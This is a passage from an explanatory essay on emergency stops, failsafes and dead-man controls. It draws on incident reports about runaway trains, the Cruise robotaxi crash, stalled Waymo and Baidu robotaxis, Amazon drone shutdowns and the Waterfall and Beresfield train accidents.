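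Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* reports the whistleblower's allegation that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch gash in the steel door. In impact tests in July 2025, he calculated that the company's robot could produce more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He then pressed for an emergency stop button to protect employees working near the robots. He claims that the company cooperated at first but later more or less abandoned the work.

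Other accounts of the complaint describe the dispute differently. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary, says he recommended maintaining a certified emergency stop and complained when the company stopped its certification efforts. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* lists an emergency-stop certification among the safety features the company allegedly removed or downgraded, and says employees allegedly stood near the robots without barriers or reliable stop controls.

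It is unclear from the summaries whether the complaint mainly alleges a missing button or an uncertified one. Without a button, a bystander can't stop the robot at all, while an uncertified button may work every time, but nobody independent has checked how often it would fail. It is also unclear what Figure's robots do when their power is cut. Certifying only the stop circuit would not cover the risk of a balancing robot falling when it loses power.

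Figure dismissed the engineer on 2 September 2025, soon after a pay rise and a good review. He says the company cited a change in business direction. A Figure spokesperson said the company dismissed him "for poor performance" and called his claims "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". As of December 2026, no trial had tested his claims, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

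### A brake that released after an hour

Early on 5 November 2018, an iron-ore train belonging to the mining company BHP made an emergency stop on a slope in Western Australia. An hour later, its brakes released and it rolled away with nobody on board. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712* (2022), explains why the brakes released.

The train had four locomotives and 268 wagons, weighed about 42,500 tonnes and was nearly 3 km long. Each wagon had a conventional air brake that, like Westinghouse's, came on when the train's air pipe lost pressure. Between 2011 and 2015, BHP had added an electronic system that applied the same brakes by sending signals through a cable, while the pipe stayed full of air. The system made all the wagons brake at once, shortened the stopping distance and let their air reservoirs keep refilling.

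At 3:38 a.m., a cable connector between two wagons disconnected. The system initially failed safely. The control devices on the wagons detected the loss of signal and applied the emergency brake, and the train stopped within about two minutes.

But the devices on the far side of the break were holding the brakes on with battery power, and were designed to switch off after 60 minutes without power or a signal from the cable. An American railway standard specified this timer to save the batteries of parked or disconnected wagons. According to the ATSB, the batteries would probably have lasted much longer. When a device switched off, the air pipe controlled the brake again. The pipe was still full, and a full pipe makes a conventional air brake release.

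The driver could have prevented this by moving the brake handle to its emergency position, which would have emptied the pipe. He secured the locomotives but did not move the handle before leaving the cab at 3:53 to apply the wagons' handbrakes. He knew the electronic system was keeping the brakes applied. A crew sent to help him mistakenly began applying handbrakes on an empty train on the next track. He was still working along the front half of his own train when he heard air escaping and saw the train lurch forward.

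The slope there was 1.5%, the steepest on that part of the line, so the train dropped 15 m for every kilometre. It reached 162 km/h, which gave it about 43 billion joules of kinetic energy, as much as the whole train would gain by falling 103 m. After about 91 km, train controllers deliberately derailed it by switching it to another track at 144 km/h. The derailment destroyed 245 wagons, two locomotives and 2 km of track, but injured nobody.

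The train also had an automatic protection system, which commanded the brakes to apply when it detected that the train was rolling, and again when the train passed a red signal and exceeded the speed limit. None of these commands had any effect, because the system could only send them through the electronic brake, which relied on the broken cable. The front locomotives and the wagons that still received the commands already had their brakes on, and the rest were beyond the break. If BHP had been running the train in its conventional mode, the same command would have emptied the air pipe.

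Soon after the accident, BHP said that the emergency air brake "was not engaged as required by the relevant operating procedure", according to Rail Express' *Crew went to wrong train prior to BHP derailment*. This is accurate, but the ATSB also found that the procedure relied heavily on the driver's memory and that BHP had not clearly told drivers why the handle mattered. BHP had also assessed the electronic brake, the air brake and the protection system mostly one by one, without working out how they would interact after a fault. The driver was probably tired on his sixth night shift in a row, though the ATSB did not conclude that this contributed.

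BHP now requires drivers to fill in a form and confirm their actions with train control before they leave the cab, and its instructions explain why they must empty the brake pipe. The ATSB (2022) closed the safety issue about the ineffective brake requests after BHP responded. Once the pipe is empty, the brakes no longer depend on the battery timer, but the air that presses them on can still leak away over time, so a train left on a slope still needs its handbrakes to hold it.

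## When is stopping itself dangerous?

BHP's ore train would have done no harm if it had stayed where it stopped, but a stopped car may block a motorway, and a drone can't stay in the air without running its motors. ISO 13850 calls for designers to work out the effects of a halt in advance. But when a machine travels, those effects change from minute to minute, and its software often has to select the safe state during the emergency.

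| | Fenced robot | Car in traffic | Drone in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of cutting the power at once | Brakes hold the arm | The car may come to rest in a lane | The drone falls |
| People the stop may harm | Someone the arm has pinned | People in the car or behind it | People underneath |
| Usual safe state | Still, with the motors off | Parked out of traffic | On the ground in a clear place |
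| What must work to reach it | Brakes | Brakes, steering, sensors and usually a map | Almost everything on board |

The last row causes most of the difficulty. A fenced robot can reach its safe state without information about its surroundings, though a legged robot may fall over. A car has to find the edge of the road before it can park there, and the fault that makes it stop may also have disabled the sensor or computer it needs to do that.

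The danger of a stop also depends on how fast the surrounding traffic is moving. A robotaxi that halts in its lane just past a bend might be a nuisance on a side street but cause a serious crash on a ring road, where drivers need more distance to stop. The engineering consultancy Exponent puts drivers' response time to an unexpected hazard at night at 2 to 3 seconds, in a report that General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. If a driver then brakes at 7 m/s², a car going 40 km/h needs 31 to 42 m to stop, and a car going 80 km/h needs 80 to 102 m.

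### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

Cruise graded its cars' faults by how much driving ability remained. With a minor fault, the car finished its shift or its trip. With a more serious one, it pulled over. If the car had lost part of its main driving system, it slowed gradually while steering away from places such as intersections. If it had lost the whole system, it stopped quickly in its lane, so a more serious fault could leave the car in a worse place.

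A separate part of the software chose what to do after a collision. On 2 October 2023, it made a bad choice. At about 9:29 p.m., a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk at 5th and Market Streets and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent reconstructed what the Cruise car did from its recorded data:

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
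|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit the woman at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She landed in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The software sent commands to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hit her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | The car came to a stop |
| 1.83 | It began to move again, with the woman underneath |
| 3.8 | The traction control reacted because her body was resisting the car's movement |
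| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggered another stop |
| 8.8 | The car came to rest after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The car had reached a reasonable stopping place by 1.78 seconds. It left again because of two errors.

The first concerned where the car had hit her. The software looked up the last tracked position of the object it had struck. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only the woman's raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side collision instead of a frontal one. After a frontal collision, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed put. Instead, it chose a less drastic response, which was to stop in the outermost lane.

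The car was already in the outermost lane, so this response should not have required any movement. But the software's map had the edge of that lane wrong, and the software did not classify the car's position as a valid stopping place, so the car drove on to find a better one.

According to Exponent, the software made this choice because it had the woman's position wrong. Its failure to recognise her as a pedestrian made no difference, because the collision software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian.

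The software also never detected that the car was dragging someone. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, an indirect and rather lucky way to detect a person under a car. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

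### Whether the car should have waited

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but the car had paused for only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote staff, even if this holds up traffic.

The argument doesn't need a precise estimate of the risk. If p is the probability that somebody is under the car, H the harm of dragging that person and B the harm of blocking the lane for a few minutes, then the car should stay whenever

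p × H > B.

If dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking the lane, the car should stay where it is whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds one in 1,000. The chance is surely far higher than that right after the car collides with something its software treats as a pedestrian. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

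Cruise had reason to want its cars out of the way, because San Francisco officials had complained for months about its robotaxis blocking streets and emergency crews. Koopman suspects that this criticism influenced the design. If he is right, the company reduced one danger of stopping and increased the other. He also points out that a "minimal risk condition" is not necessarily the least risky option.

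There is less agreement about the first impact. Koopman emphasises that the car could have avoided the woman if it had braked as soon as she landed in its lane. Exponent's figures support this, but only if the car had commanded braking at that instant, with no reaction time. Exponent thought that a human driver probably could not have avoided her. Koopman's other criticism seems stronger. A few seconds earlier, the Cruise car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived.

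### What the recall changed

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covered 950 units of its driving software. According to the report, the car could try to pull over when it should stay still after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. Cruise updated the collision detection software and stated that a car with the update would have stayed still on 2 October. The report doesn't explain what rule the new software follows, so it is unclear whether the car would also stay still after other confusing collisions.

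Cruise estimated that, without the update, its cars might have had another collision of this kind, bad enough to seriously injure someone, once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, that would mean one such collision about every 15 weeks at the high end of the estimated risk, and one every three years or so at the low end.

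Regulators nearly missed the dragging, the most important part of the accident. Cruise's first two written reports to the federal road-safety agency left it out, and the video the company showed to journalists ended before it. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated for Cruise, found that the company had meant to show officials the full video. The firm also found that connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it properly, and that nobody described the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless rides, so the remedy was never properly tested on the road.

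### The power cut in San Francisco

Two years after the Cruise crash, robotaxis in San Francisco had the opposite problem and stayed still when they should have moved. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes they first sent a request to remote staff to confirm it was safe to go. The cars that sent requests then waited for an answer.

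The requests caused few problems for the first five hours. At about 5 p.m. they began to arrive much faster than usual, and answers took longer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to park or return to their depots.

Even a small overload can cause long delays. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive. After 55 minutes, 275 requests are waiting, and a new one waits almost 14 minutes for an answer. With 19 requests a minute, there would be hardly any queue. These figures are invented, and a real queue would grow more slowly because a stuck car sends no further requests. Even so, a procedure that had worked in smaller outages could fail quite suddenly in a large one.

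Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the car. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it is an upper limit on the number of stops caused by dark signals.

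SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote after a hearing on 2 March 2026 that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled. This can't be right if only 829 were in the area. The authority probably mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals does agree with Waymo's, since 63 is just under 4% of 1,593.

The city was more concerned about where the cars stalled than how many did. According to SFCTA, at least three of them obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. In its filing, Waymo mentions only two cases in which emergency crews moved a car by hand, and says it can't speculate about the crews' experience. At the hearing, Waymo apologised but declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic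 or how many remote staff it has per car.

Some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and remote staff handle each car separately.

For any single car, waiting for confirmation was cautious and did little harm. The trouble arose because hundreds of cars waited for the same reason and relied on the same group of people. This resembles the common-cause failures that defeat two-channel stop circuits, except that every car did what Waymo had designed it to do.

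Waymo has since made two changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now sets off an internal alert, so staff can react sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and cuts the number of requests. The second change probably helps more because it makes the cars less dependent on remote staff. But cars will also enter dark intersections more often without a person having checked, so Waymo is accepting a little more risk at each crossing to reduce the risk of gridlock.

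### Robotaxis stuck on Wuhan's ring roads

On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan, China, stopped in the middle of the road. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. The police attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure and said nobody was injured. A traffic police officer said in a video that at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters (2026).

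Gioino (2026) reports in Fortune that the cars stopped on major roads, including elevated ones, and that some passengers were stuck for up to two hours. The doors did open, but a longer version of the Reuters story on GDN Online adds that some passengers hesitated to get out because of the heavy traffic, so being able to leave a stopped car did not make them safe.

FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a Chinese news report on the return of Wuhan's robotaxi service, quotes a passenger whose car halted after a turn. The screen said that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the SOS button and reached customer service within seconds. The representative blamed a network fault and suggested getting out. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article from the broadcaster Phoenix's technology pages, says that neither the SOS button nor the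 phone in the car brought effective help to people on the elevated road, and that traffic police eventually got them out. It also says that several drivers ran into the back of stationary robotaxis.

The cause is not certain. 凤凰网科技 attributes the stoppage to the cars losing communication with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" response that stopped each car where it was. This explanation is consistent with so many cars stopping at once and with what the agent told the passenger. Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April that the findings would become public, but according to FintecDaily, Baidu had not published the cause or its remedies as of September 2026.

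If the explanation is right, the cars treated the lost connection as a heartbeat failure and stopped, which is a suitable response for a factory machine behind a fence. But a car on a ring road that has lost its connection can usually still see, steer and brake, so it could leave at the next exit and park. Stopping at once makes sense only if the car can't drive safely without the connection, and in that case the car relies on the connection too heavily.

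凤凰网科技 reports that the final draft of a mandatory Chinese safety standard for automated driving, completed on 16 June 2026, requires the car to handle unstable communications or a failure of remote assistance with its own on-board systems. The car could still stop, but the manufacturer would have to show that the car can choose a reasonable place to stop by itself.

Baidu suspended the whole service in Wuhan the day after the stoppage. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China also stopped granting new robotaxi authorisations for a few months and resumed in July. Users in some suburban districts of Wuhan could book rides again from August. By late November, Baidu was road-testing there to prepare for a phased return to commercial service, according to *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business news site.

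### Amazon's drones that shut down in the air

In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones switched off their own motors during test flights in Oregon. Bloomberg reported the cause in May 2025, citing NTSB documents. In rain, the lidar that measured the drones' height gave false readings indicating that they had landed. The software then cut power to the propellers, as it would after any landing. One drone was at 217 feet (66 m) and the other at 183 feet (56 m).

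Without air resistance, an object dropped from 66 m hits the ground after 3.7 seconds at 36 m/s, or about 130 km/h. At that speed, anything heavier than about 120 g has more than 80 joules of kinetic energy, the European threshold that the Airspeeder far exceeded. Air resistance would have slowed the drones somewhat, but they would still have been very dangerous to anyone underneath.

Stopping the motors is the safest thing a drone can do on the ground, so the command itself was sound. The software used it in the wrong place because it had the wrong information about where the drone was. The Cruise car was similarly wrong about the position of the woman it had hit.

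An earlier Amazon drone had contact switches on its underside that closed when it stood on the ground. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that Amazon had removed these switches from the MK30 and that keeping them might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the report misleading and disputed that the older system would have prevented the accidents.

Amazon's argument has some merit, because the effect of a switch depends on how the software uses it. Suppose a lidar and a contact switch each falsely detect a landing once in 1,000 flights and each miss one real landing in 100.

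| Rule for cutting the motors | False shutdown in the air | Motors stay on after landing |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor reports a landing | About 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Both sensors report a landing | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 50 |

With the first rule, adding a switch would have made a false shutdown more likely. With the second, the two MK30s would have kept flying as long as their switches worked, because nothing was pressing the switches. The second rule is almost certainly better at a fenced test site, where propellers that keep turning after a landing endanger few people, but the choice would be harder in a customer's garden.

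The one-in-a-million figure also assumes that the sensors fail independently. Rain that disrupts one lidar would probably disrupt the other, but it would have little effect on a mechanical switch. A simple plausibility check might also have helped, because a drone that was 66 m up a moment ago can't be on the ground now.

### What a drone should do when it loses its link

A drone that has lost only its radio link is usually in good working order. Its motors, sensors and flight controller still function, so it can carry out a plan. The operator has to choose the plan before take-off, and PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, offers holding position, returning, landing and terminating the flight as settings. Each of the main options is the least harmful one in some circumstances:

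| What the drone does | When this is least harmful | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hovers or circles | The link will probably come back soon, the battery is well charged and the airspace is clear | The battery runs down and the drone has to land wherever it is |
| Returns | It knows its position, the route is free of obstacles and it has enough energy | It hits a building or crane on the way, or runs out of power |
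| Lands at once | The battery is low or its position is uncertain, and the ground below is clear | It comes down on people, a road or water |
| Cuts its motors | It is leaving its permitted area or no longer flying under control, and nobody is underneath | It falls, and nobody can steer it |
| Continues its flight | It is following an approved route where the operator expects gaps in radio coverage | Nobody can intervene if something else goes wrong |

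An aircraft that continues its planned route ends at a landing place, but one that continues on its last command, as the Airspeeder did, holds the same throttle setting until its battery runs out.

The best option can change within a minute. Suppose a drone is 2 km from home, flies at 10 m/s and has four minutes of battery left. In still air, the return takes 200 seconds, so if the drone leaves immediately it gets back with 40 seconds to spare. If it first hovers for a minute in the hope of regaining the link, it no longer has enough battery to get home. A headwind of 5 m/s doubles the return time to 400 seconds, so the drone should look for somewhere to land immediately. A fixed rule such as "hover for 60 seconds, then return" would fail in both cases, so the software should keep comparing the energy the drone has left with the energy it needs to get home.

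A drone that has lost its control link also needs to be predictable. Large drones that share airspace with crewed aircraft can broadcast transponder code 7400, which tells air traffic controllers that the link has failed. Controllers can then keep other aircraft away from the drone's planned route, but this only helps if the drone follows it. An autopilot that leaves the planned route for a better one may therefore cause more danger than one that sticks to a mediocre plan.

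Cutting the motors is the only option in the table that doesn't need a working flight controller. It is therefore the last resort when the controller has failed, but a poor response to losing only the radio signal. A parachute slows the fall, but the wind may then carry the drone away from the empty ground the operator had chosen. The parachute also needs enough height to open, so a drone flying low over people may have no harmless way to stop.

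## Does a dead-man switch notice an absent or incapacitated operator?

A dead-man switch is meant to stop the machine when nobody fit to control it is at the controls. It can't measure fitness or attention directly, so it detects something simpler, such as the pressure of a foot or a reply to an alarm. That usually indicates that a capable person is there, but the switch fails when it doesn't, for example when an unconscious driver's foot keeps pressing a pedal.

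| Control | What it measures | Whom it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Train driver's pedal | Pressure within a certain range | A collapsed driver whose legs rest on it |
| Vigilance alarm | A button press within a set time | A drowsy driver who presses out of habit |
| Three-position enabling device | A grip that is neither slack nor tight | A worker who is looking the other way |
| Steering-wheel sensor | Small turning forces on the wheel | A driver who is reading a phone |
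| Driver-facing camera | The direction of the head and eyes | A driver who faces the road but is thinking about something else |
| Software heartbeat | Messages that arrive on time | An operator who has walked away from a running program |

### The Waterfall train accident

On 31 January 2003, a four-carriage passenger train overturned on a bend about 2 km south of Waterfall station in New South Wales, Australia, killing the driver and six of the 47 passengers. The NSW Ministry of Transport's report, *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation*, concludes that the driver very probably became incapacitated soon after leaving the station, with the train at full power. The train entered the bend at about 117 km/h. The speed limit there was 60 km/h, and the train would overturn at about 110 km/h. According to Research Data Australia, a separate Special Commission of Inquiry found that the driver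 had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest.

The driver could keep the brakes off either by twisting the handle of the power lever and holding it there or by pressing a pedal into its middle position. Too little or too much pressure on the pedal triggered the emergency brakes, unless the driver was also holding the handle. Investigators tested these parts after the crash and found they worked correctly.

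The weakness was how little force held the pedal in place. On the crashed train and five others, setting the pedal took 84 to 96 newtons (N), about the weight of a 9 kg load. The pedal then stayed set until the force fell to between 39 and 54 N, the weight of 4 to 5.5 kg. The specifications gave no minimum for this release force.

Investigators tested whether the weight of resting legs could hold the pedal in position. They put three police volunteers of the driver's height and weight in a train simulator and asked them to pretend to be incapacitated. With both feet forward on the pedal, the legs of a person weighing more than 110 kg were heavy enough to hold it in position. With the legs crossed, one foot was enough. The twist handle sometimes stayed in position too, but the volunteers could not repeat this reliably. Trials in the unused cab of a moving train confirmed the simulator results.

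Three volunteers are enough to show that this can happen, but not how often. Nobody knows exactly how the driver was sitting. He weighed about 118 kg, and the investigators thought his legs had probably held the pedal.

State Rail, the operator, had known about the problem for more than 14 years. In November 1988, one of its instructors wrote that "the weight of my legs will hold the deadman during motoring". The manufacturer replied in 1990 that it could not reproduce the effect, and in 1991 that it was theoretically possible for a driver heavier than 115 kg. Letters, studies and risk assessments followed, but the only change investigators could find was that State Rail had altered the direction in which the handle twisted, for occupational health reasons.

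The manufacturer's figure apparently caused less concern than it should have. Obesity raises the risk of heart disease, so the pedal was least dependable for some of the drivers most likely to need it. This is another common-cause failure, with the operator's body as the shared component.

Routine testing couldn't reveal the fault. Drivers checked the pedal's basic operation daily, and maintenance staff checked it every 90 days. The only documented method was to press the pedal with a foot until a light came on. This confirmed that a foot could set the pedal, but didn't test whether the pedal would release if the driver's leg went limp.

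State Rail also counted on the guard at the rear of the train, who had an emergency brake. But it had not trained guards to recognise a speeding train, and some were reluctant to challenge a driver. This guard realised something was wrong only when the train did not brake at the usual place, and by then it was too late.

Other railways had pedals with the same weakness. In its report on a 2001 accident at Footscray in Melbourne, the ATSB noted that the weight of a driver's lower leg can sometimes keep a pedal at the correct pressure even when the driver is incapacitated.

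### Alarms that demand a reply

A vigilance system requires the driver to act at intervals, for example by pressing a button. If the driver doesn't respond, it typically gives a visual warning, then an audible one, and finally applies the brakes. An incapacitated driver's dead weight can't keep pressing a button, so the system can detect the incapacity that the Waterfall pedal missed.

The train at Waterfall had no such system. A study for the Special Commission found that the kind fitted to State Rail's intercity trains would have prevented the accident by slowing the train below its overturning speed. But there was little time to spare, because the train overturned only about 70 seconds after the driver applied full power.

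An older type of vigilance system had failed to prevent a collision in the same state just over five years earlier. On 23 October 1997, a loaded coal train weighing about 7,600 tonnes ran into the back of another at Beresfield. According to the New South Wales Department of Transport's *Coal Train Collision*, the system flashed a light after 60 seconds without a response, added a bell 17 seconds later, and applied the brakes after another 17 seconds. Either the driver or the observer, the second crew member in the cab, could prevent the braking by pressing a button.

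The locomotive's recorder shows what happened:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:30:15 | The train passed a caution signal |
| 6:30:54 | Someone pressed the vigilance button |
| 6:31:20 | Someone pressed it again |
| 6:31:46 | The train passed a stop signal at 63 km/h |
| 6:32:02 | The emergency brakes began to apply |
| 6:32:25 | The train hit the one ahead at 50 km/h |

The second press came 26 seconds after the first, long before the light was due to flash, so the alarm can't have prompted it. The crew member was probably pressing out of habit. Each press restarted the timer, even though the train had just passed a caution signal and was still gaining speed.

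Investigators thought the driver was probably experiencing "Automatic Behaviour Syndrome", in which a tired person can carry on with simple, familiar tasks but can't respond quickly to more critical ones. The driver had waved back to the driver of a passing train shortly before the collision, which fits this explanation. But the evidence is indirect, because the crew remembered very little and the recorder did not distinguish between the two buttons. Both crew members had been working shifts that would have left them significantly fatigued, so a second person in the cab offered less protection than one might expect.

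The alarm was also slow. If a driver collapsed just after pressing the button, 94 seconds would pass before the brakes came on. At 63 km/h, a train travels more than 1.6 km in that time. The same timer would have been too slow at Waterfall, where the train overturned after about 70 seconds. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport, only systems that take account of the train's speed and the driver's use of the controls could complete the cycle in under 60 seconds.

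Shortening the interval has a drawback too, because it gives drivers more practice at pressing without thinking. A driver who has to respond once a minute does so 480 times in an eight-hour shift. The New South Wales Department of Transport recommended asking for specific responses at random instead, without making them so demanding that they distract from driving. It thought a system linked to the signals would be better still, because the driver would have to explicitly acknowledge a caution or stop signal to keep the brakes off.

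### Checking the train as well as the driver

A train stop is a trackside device that brakes any train passing a red signal, whatever the driver's condition. At Beresfield, the stop signal was 678 m from the point of impact and the train needed at most 579 m to stop, so a train stop would have halted it with about 100 m to spare. A train stop would not have braked the train at Waterfall, because the signals ahead were clear.

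So these protections complement each other. After Waterfall, the Special Commission recommended that every train have at least two independent engineering defences against an incapacitated driver. *Status of Waterfall rail accident recommendations* (2018), from Australia's rail safety regulator, ONRSR, lists this as implemented. The state government counted dead-man controls, vigilance systems and train stops as such defences. Two devices that a driver could satisfy with the same absent-minded movement would add much less protection than one that checks the driver and one that checks the train.

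The ATSB warned that vigilance systems may be less effective on metropolitan railways, because trains run close together and drivers already have a heavy workload.

### Letting go or clenching

An enabling device is designed for a different situation, in which a robot programmer is awake, close to the arm and suddenly frightened. IDEC's *What is a 3-position enabling switch?* explains that the switch stops the robot whether the programmer lets go or clenches, because nobody can predict which will happen. The American robot standard ANSI/RIA R15.06, quoted in *Operation of enabling switches*, also refers to tests in which people reacted either way.

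An older two-position switch stops the robot only if the person lets go, so someone who clenches it in an emergency keeps the robot enabled. Control Design's *Machinery Safeguarding Design* reports that many people instinctively tighten their grip when in danger, especially on something that is supposed to protect them.

The forces have to suit the hand, however. A programmer may hold the switch for hours, so the middle position should need little effort. The step from there to the clenched position has to be firm enough that a tired hand doesn't push through it by accident, but not so firm that a weak hand can't push through it in a fright. Kamatani, Watanabe and colleagues, in *Development of Universal Three-position Enabling Switches to Achieve High Level of Safety*, give the figures for three grips made by their employer, IDEC:

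| Grip | Force to hold the middle position | Force to clench past it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 N | 46 N |
| Lighter | 4 N | 30 N |
| Lighter and slimmer | 3 N | 27 N |

The researchers asked 42 people of various ages to rank the grips. People with hands longer than 190 mm slightly favoured the original, those with medium-sized hands the lighter one, and those with hands 170 mm or shorter the slimmer one. The researchers suspected that some people with large hands rejected the lighter grip because they might accidentally squeeze it too hard and interrupt their work.

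This survey measured preferences without startling the participants. It helps employers choose a comfortable switch, but doesn't establish how hard people squeeze when a robot suddenly moves toward them. The argument for the third position is strong even without that figure, because a two-position switch doesn't protect an operator who clenches it.

Letting go after a clench must not restart the robot either. The switch passes back through its middle position as the hand relaxes, so its contacts stay open until the person releases it completely and presses it again. DGUV states that robots built since February 2007 may use only three-position switches, though two-position ones remain on older machines. A switch responds only to the person holding it. DGUV says that if other people have to be in the danger zone, the employer needs to provide further protection, such as a switch for each of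 them.

Robots respond differently when the operator lets go of the switch. Universal Robots' *3PE Teach Pendant Button Functions* describes a pendant whose button, when let go in manual mode, stops the arm but leaves it powered with the brakes released. DGUV recommends a category 0 or 1 stop for enabling switches, and both end with the power off.

The Waterfall pedal also had a middle position, and pressing harder or more lightly applied the brakes. This protects against a sudden change in force, but it didn't help at Waterfall because the driver's legs probably kept pressing steadily within the permitted range. A hand-held switch is less prone to this problem because an unconscious person's grip normally slackens, but it can't detect when a programmer holding it correctly is looking away from the robot.

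### Hands on the wheel and eyes on the road

Cars with partial automation steer and brake by themselves but need a driver ready to take over. Many check this with a sensor that measures torque, the turning force the driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. A hand resting on the wheel may apply too little torque to register, while a driver watching a film can apply enough with an occasional tug.

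The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, published a month-long study in 2024 in which 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and received 3,858 warnings to pay attention. In about half of the cases, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to register. Many of the warnings were therefore false alarms even by the system's own standard of hands on the wheel. When false alarms are frequent, drivers learn to nudge the wheel automatically, much as the crew at Beresfield pressed the button.

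The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. It found that Tesla had combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with permissive controls, and that foreseeable misuse had apparently contributed to at least 13 fatal crashes. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings. NHTSA then opened a new inquiry into whether the recall was adequate, partly because some updated cars had crashed.

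A camera that tracks the driver's head and eyes measures something closer to attention. It could have detected that the operator in the Tempe crash kept looking down at her phone, which a torque sensor could not have done. It can also detect closed eyes or a slumped head, so it might have worked at Waterfall. It might not have worked at Beresfield, because a person in an automatic state may still face the track with open eyes.

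Cameras also need clear rules for what counts as inattention and a firm response when it continues. When IIHS rated 14 partial automation systems in March 2024, none met all its requirements for driver monitoring, though several used cameras. It is probably best to combine cameras with steering-wheel sensors, because a driver can watch the road with no hand near the wheel, or hold the wheel while looking at a phone. If the driver doesn't respond to alerts from either, the car still has to find a safe place to stop.

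### The heartbeat of a robot dog

The four-legged robot Spot uses a heartbeat as part of its software e-stop. The programs that send the messages are called endpoints, and one of them may run on the operator's tablet. The procedure has five steps:

1. A program sends the robot a configuration. According to Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, this states exactly how many endpoints to expect, the role of each and how often it must check in.
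2. Each endpoint registers with the robot and takes one of these roles. DroneDeploy, whose software works with Spot, explains that it must also change its stop level from "cut" to "none", which means that it is not requesting a stop.
3. Once every endpoint has registered and is checking in, an operator can turn on the motors.
4. The endpoints keep checking in while the robot works.
5. If one of them misses its deadline, or checks in but withholds permission to operate, the robot turns off its motor power. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* describes both cases.

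This arrangement stops the robot if the program crashes, the tablet battery runs flat or the radio link is lost. But the check-in messages come from a program, not a person. Boston Dynamics' *Creating an E-Stop endpoint* provides one example program with a red stop button on the screen and another without a graphical display. If the operator leaves the room or collapses, such a program can keep checking in, and the robot keeps working. To detect the operator's absence, a designer would have to make the check-in depend on the operator, for instance by sending it only while a person holds a switch.

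A programmer can also set a timeout so long that the heartbeat is almost useless. The software accepts up to 65,530 seconds (more than 18 hours) for the main endpoint. From version 3.3, it also accepts a configuration with no endpoints. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* describes a newer function that takes over part of this work and automatically adopts the timeout of any e-stop endpoint that registers.

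Choosing a good timeout involves a trade-off. Suppose that an endpoint sends a message every half second, that 1% of messages get lost at random, and that the robot is walking at 1.5 m/s. These figures are invented, but they show how quickly the two risks change over an eight-hour shift of 57,600 messages:

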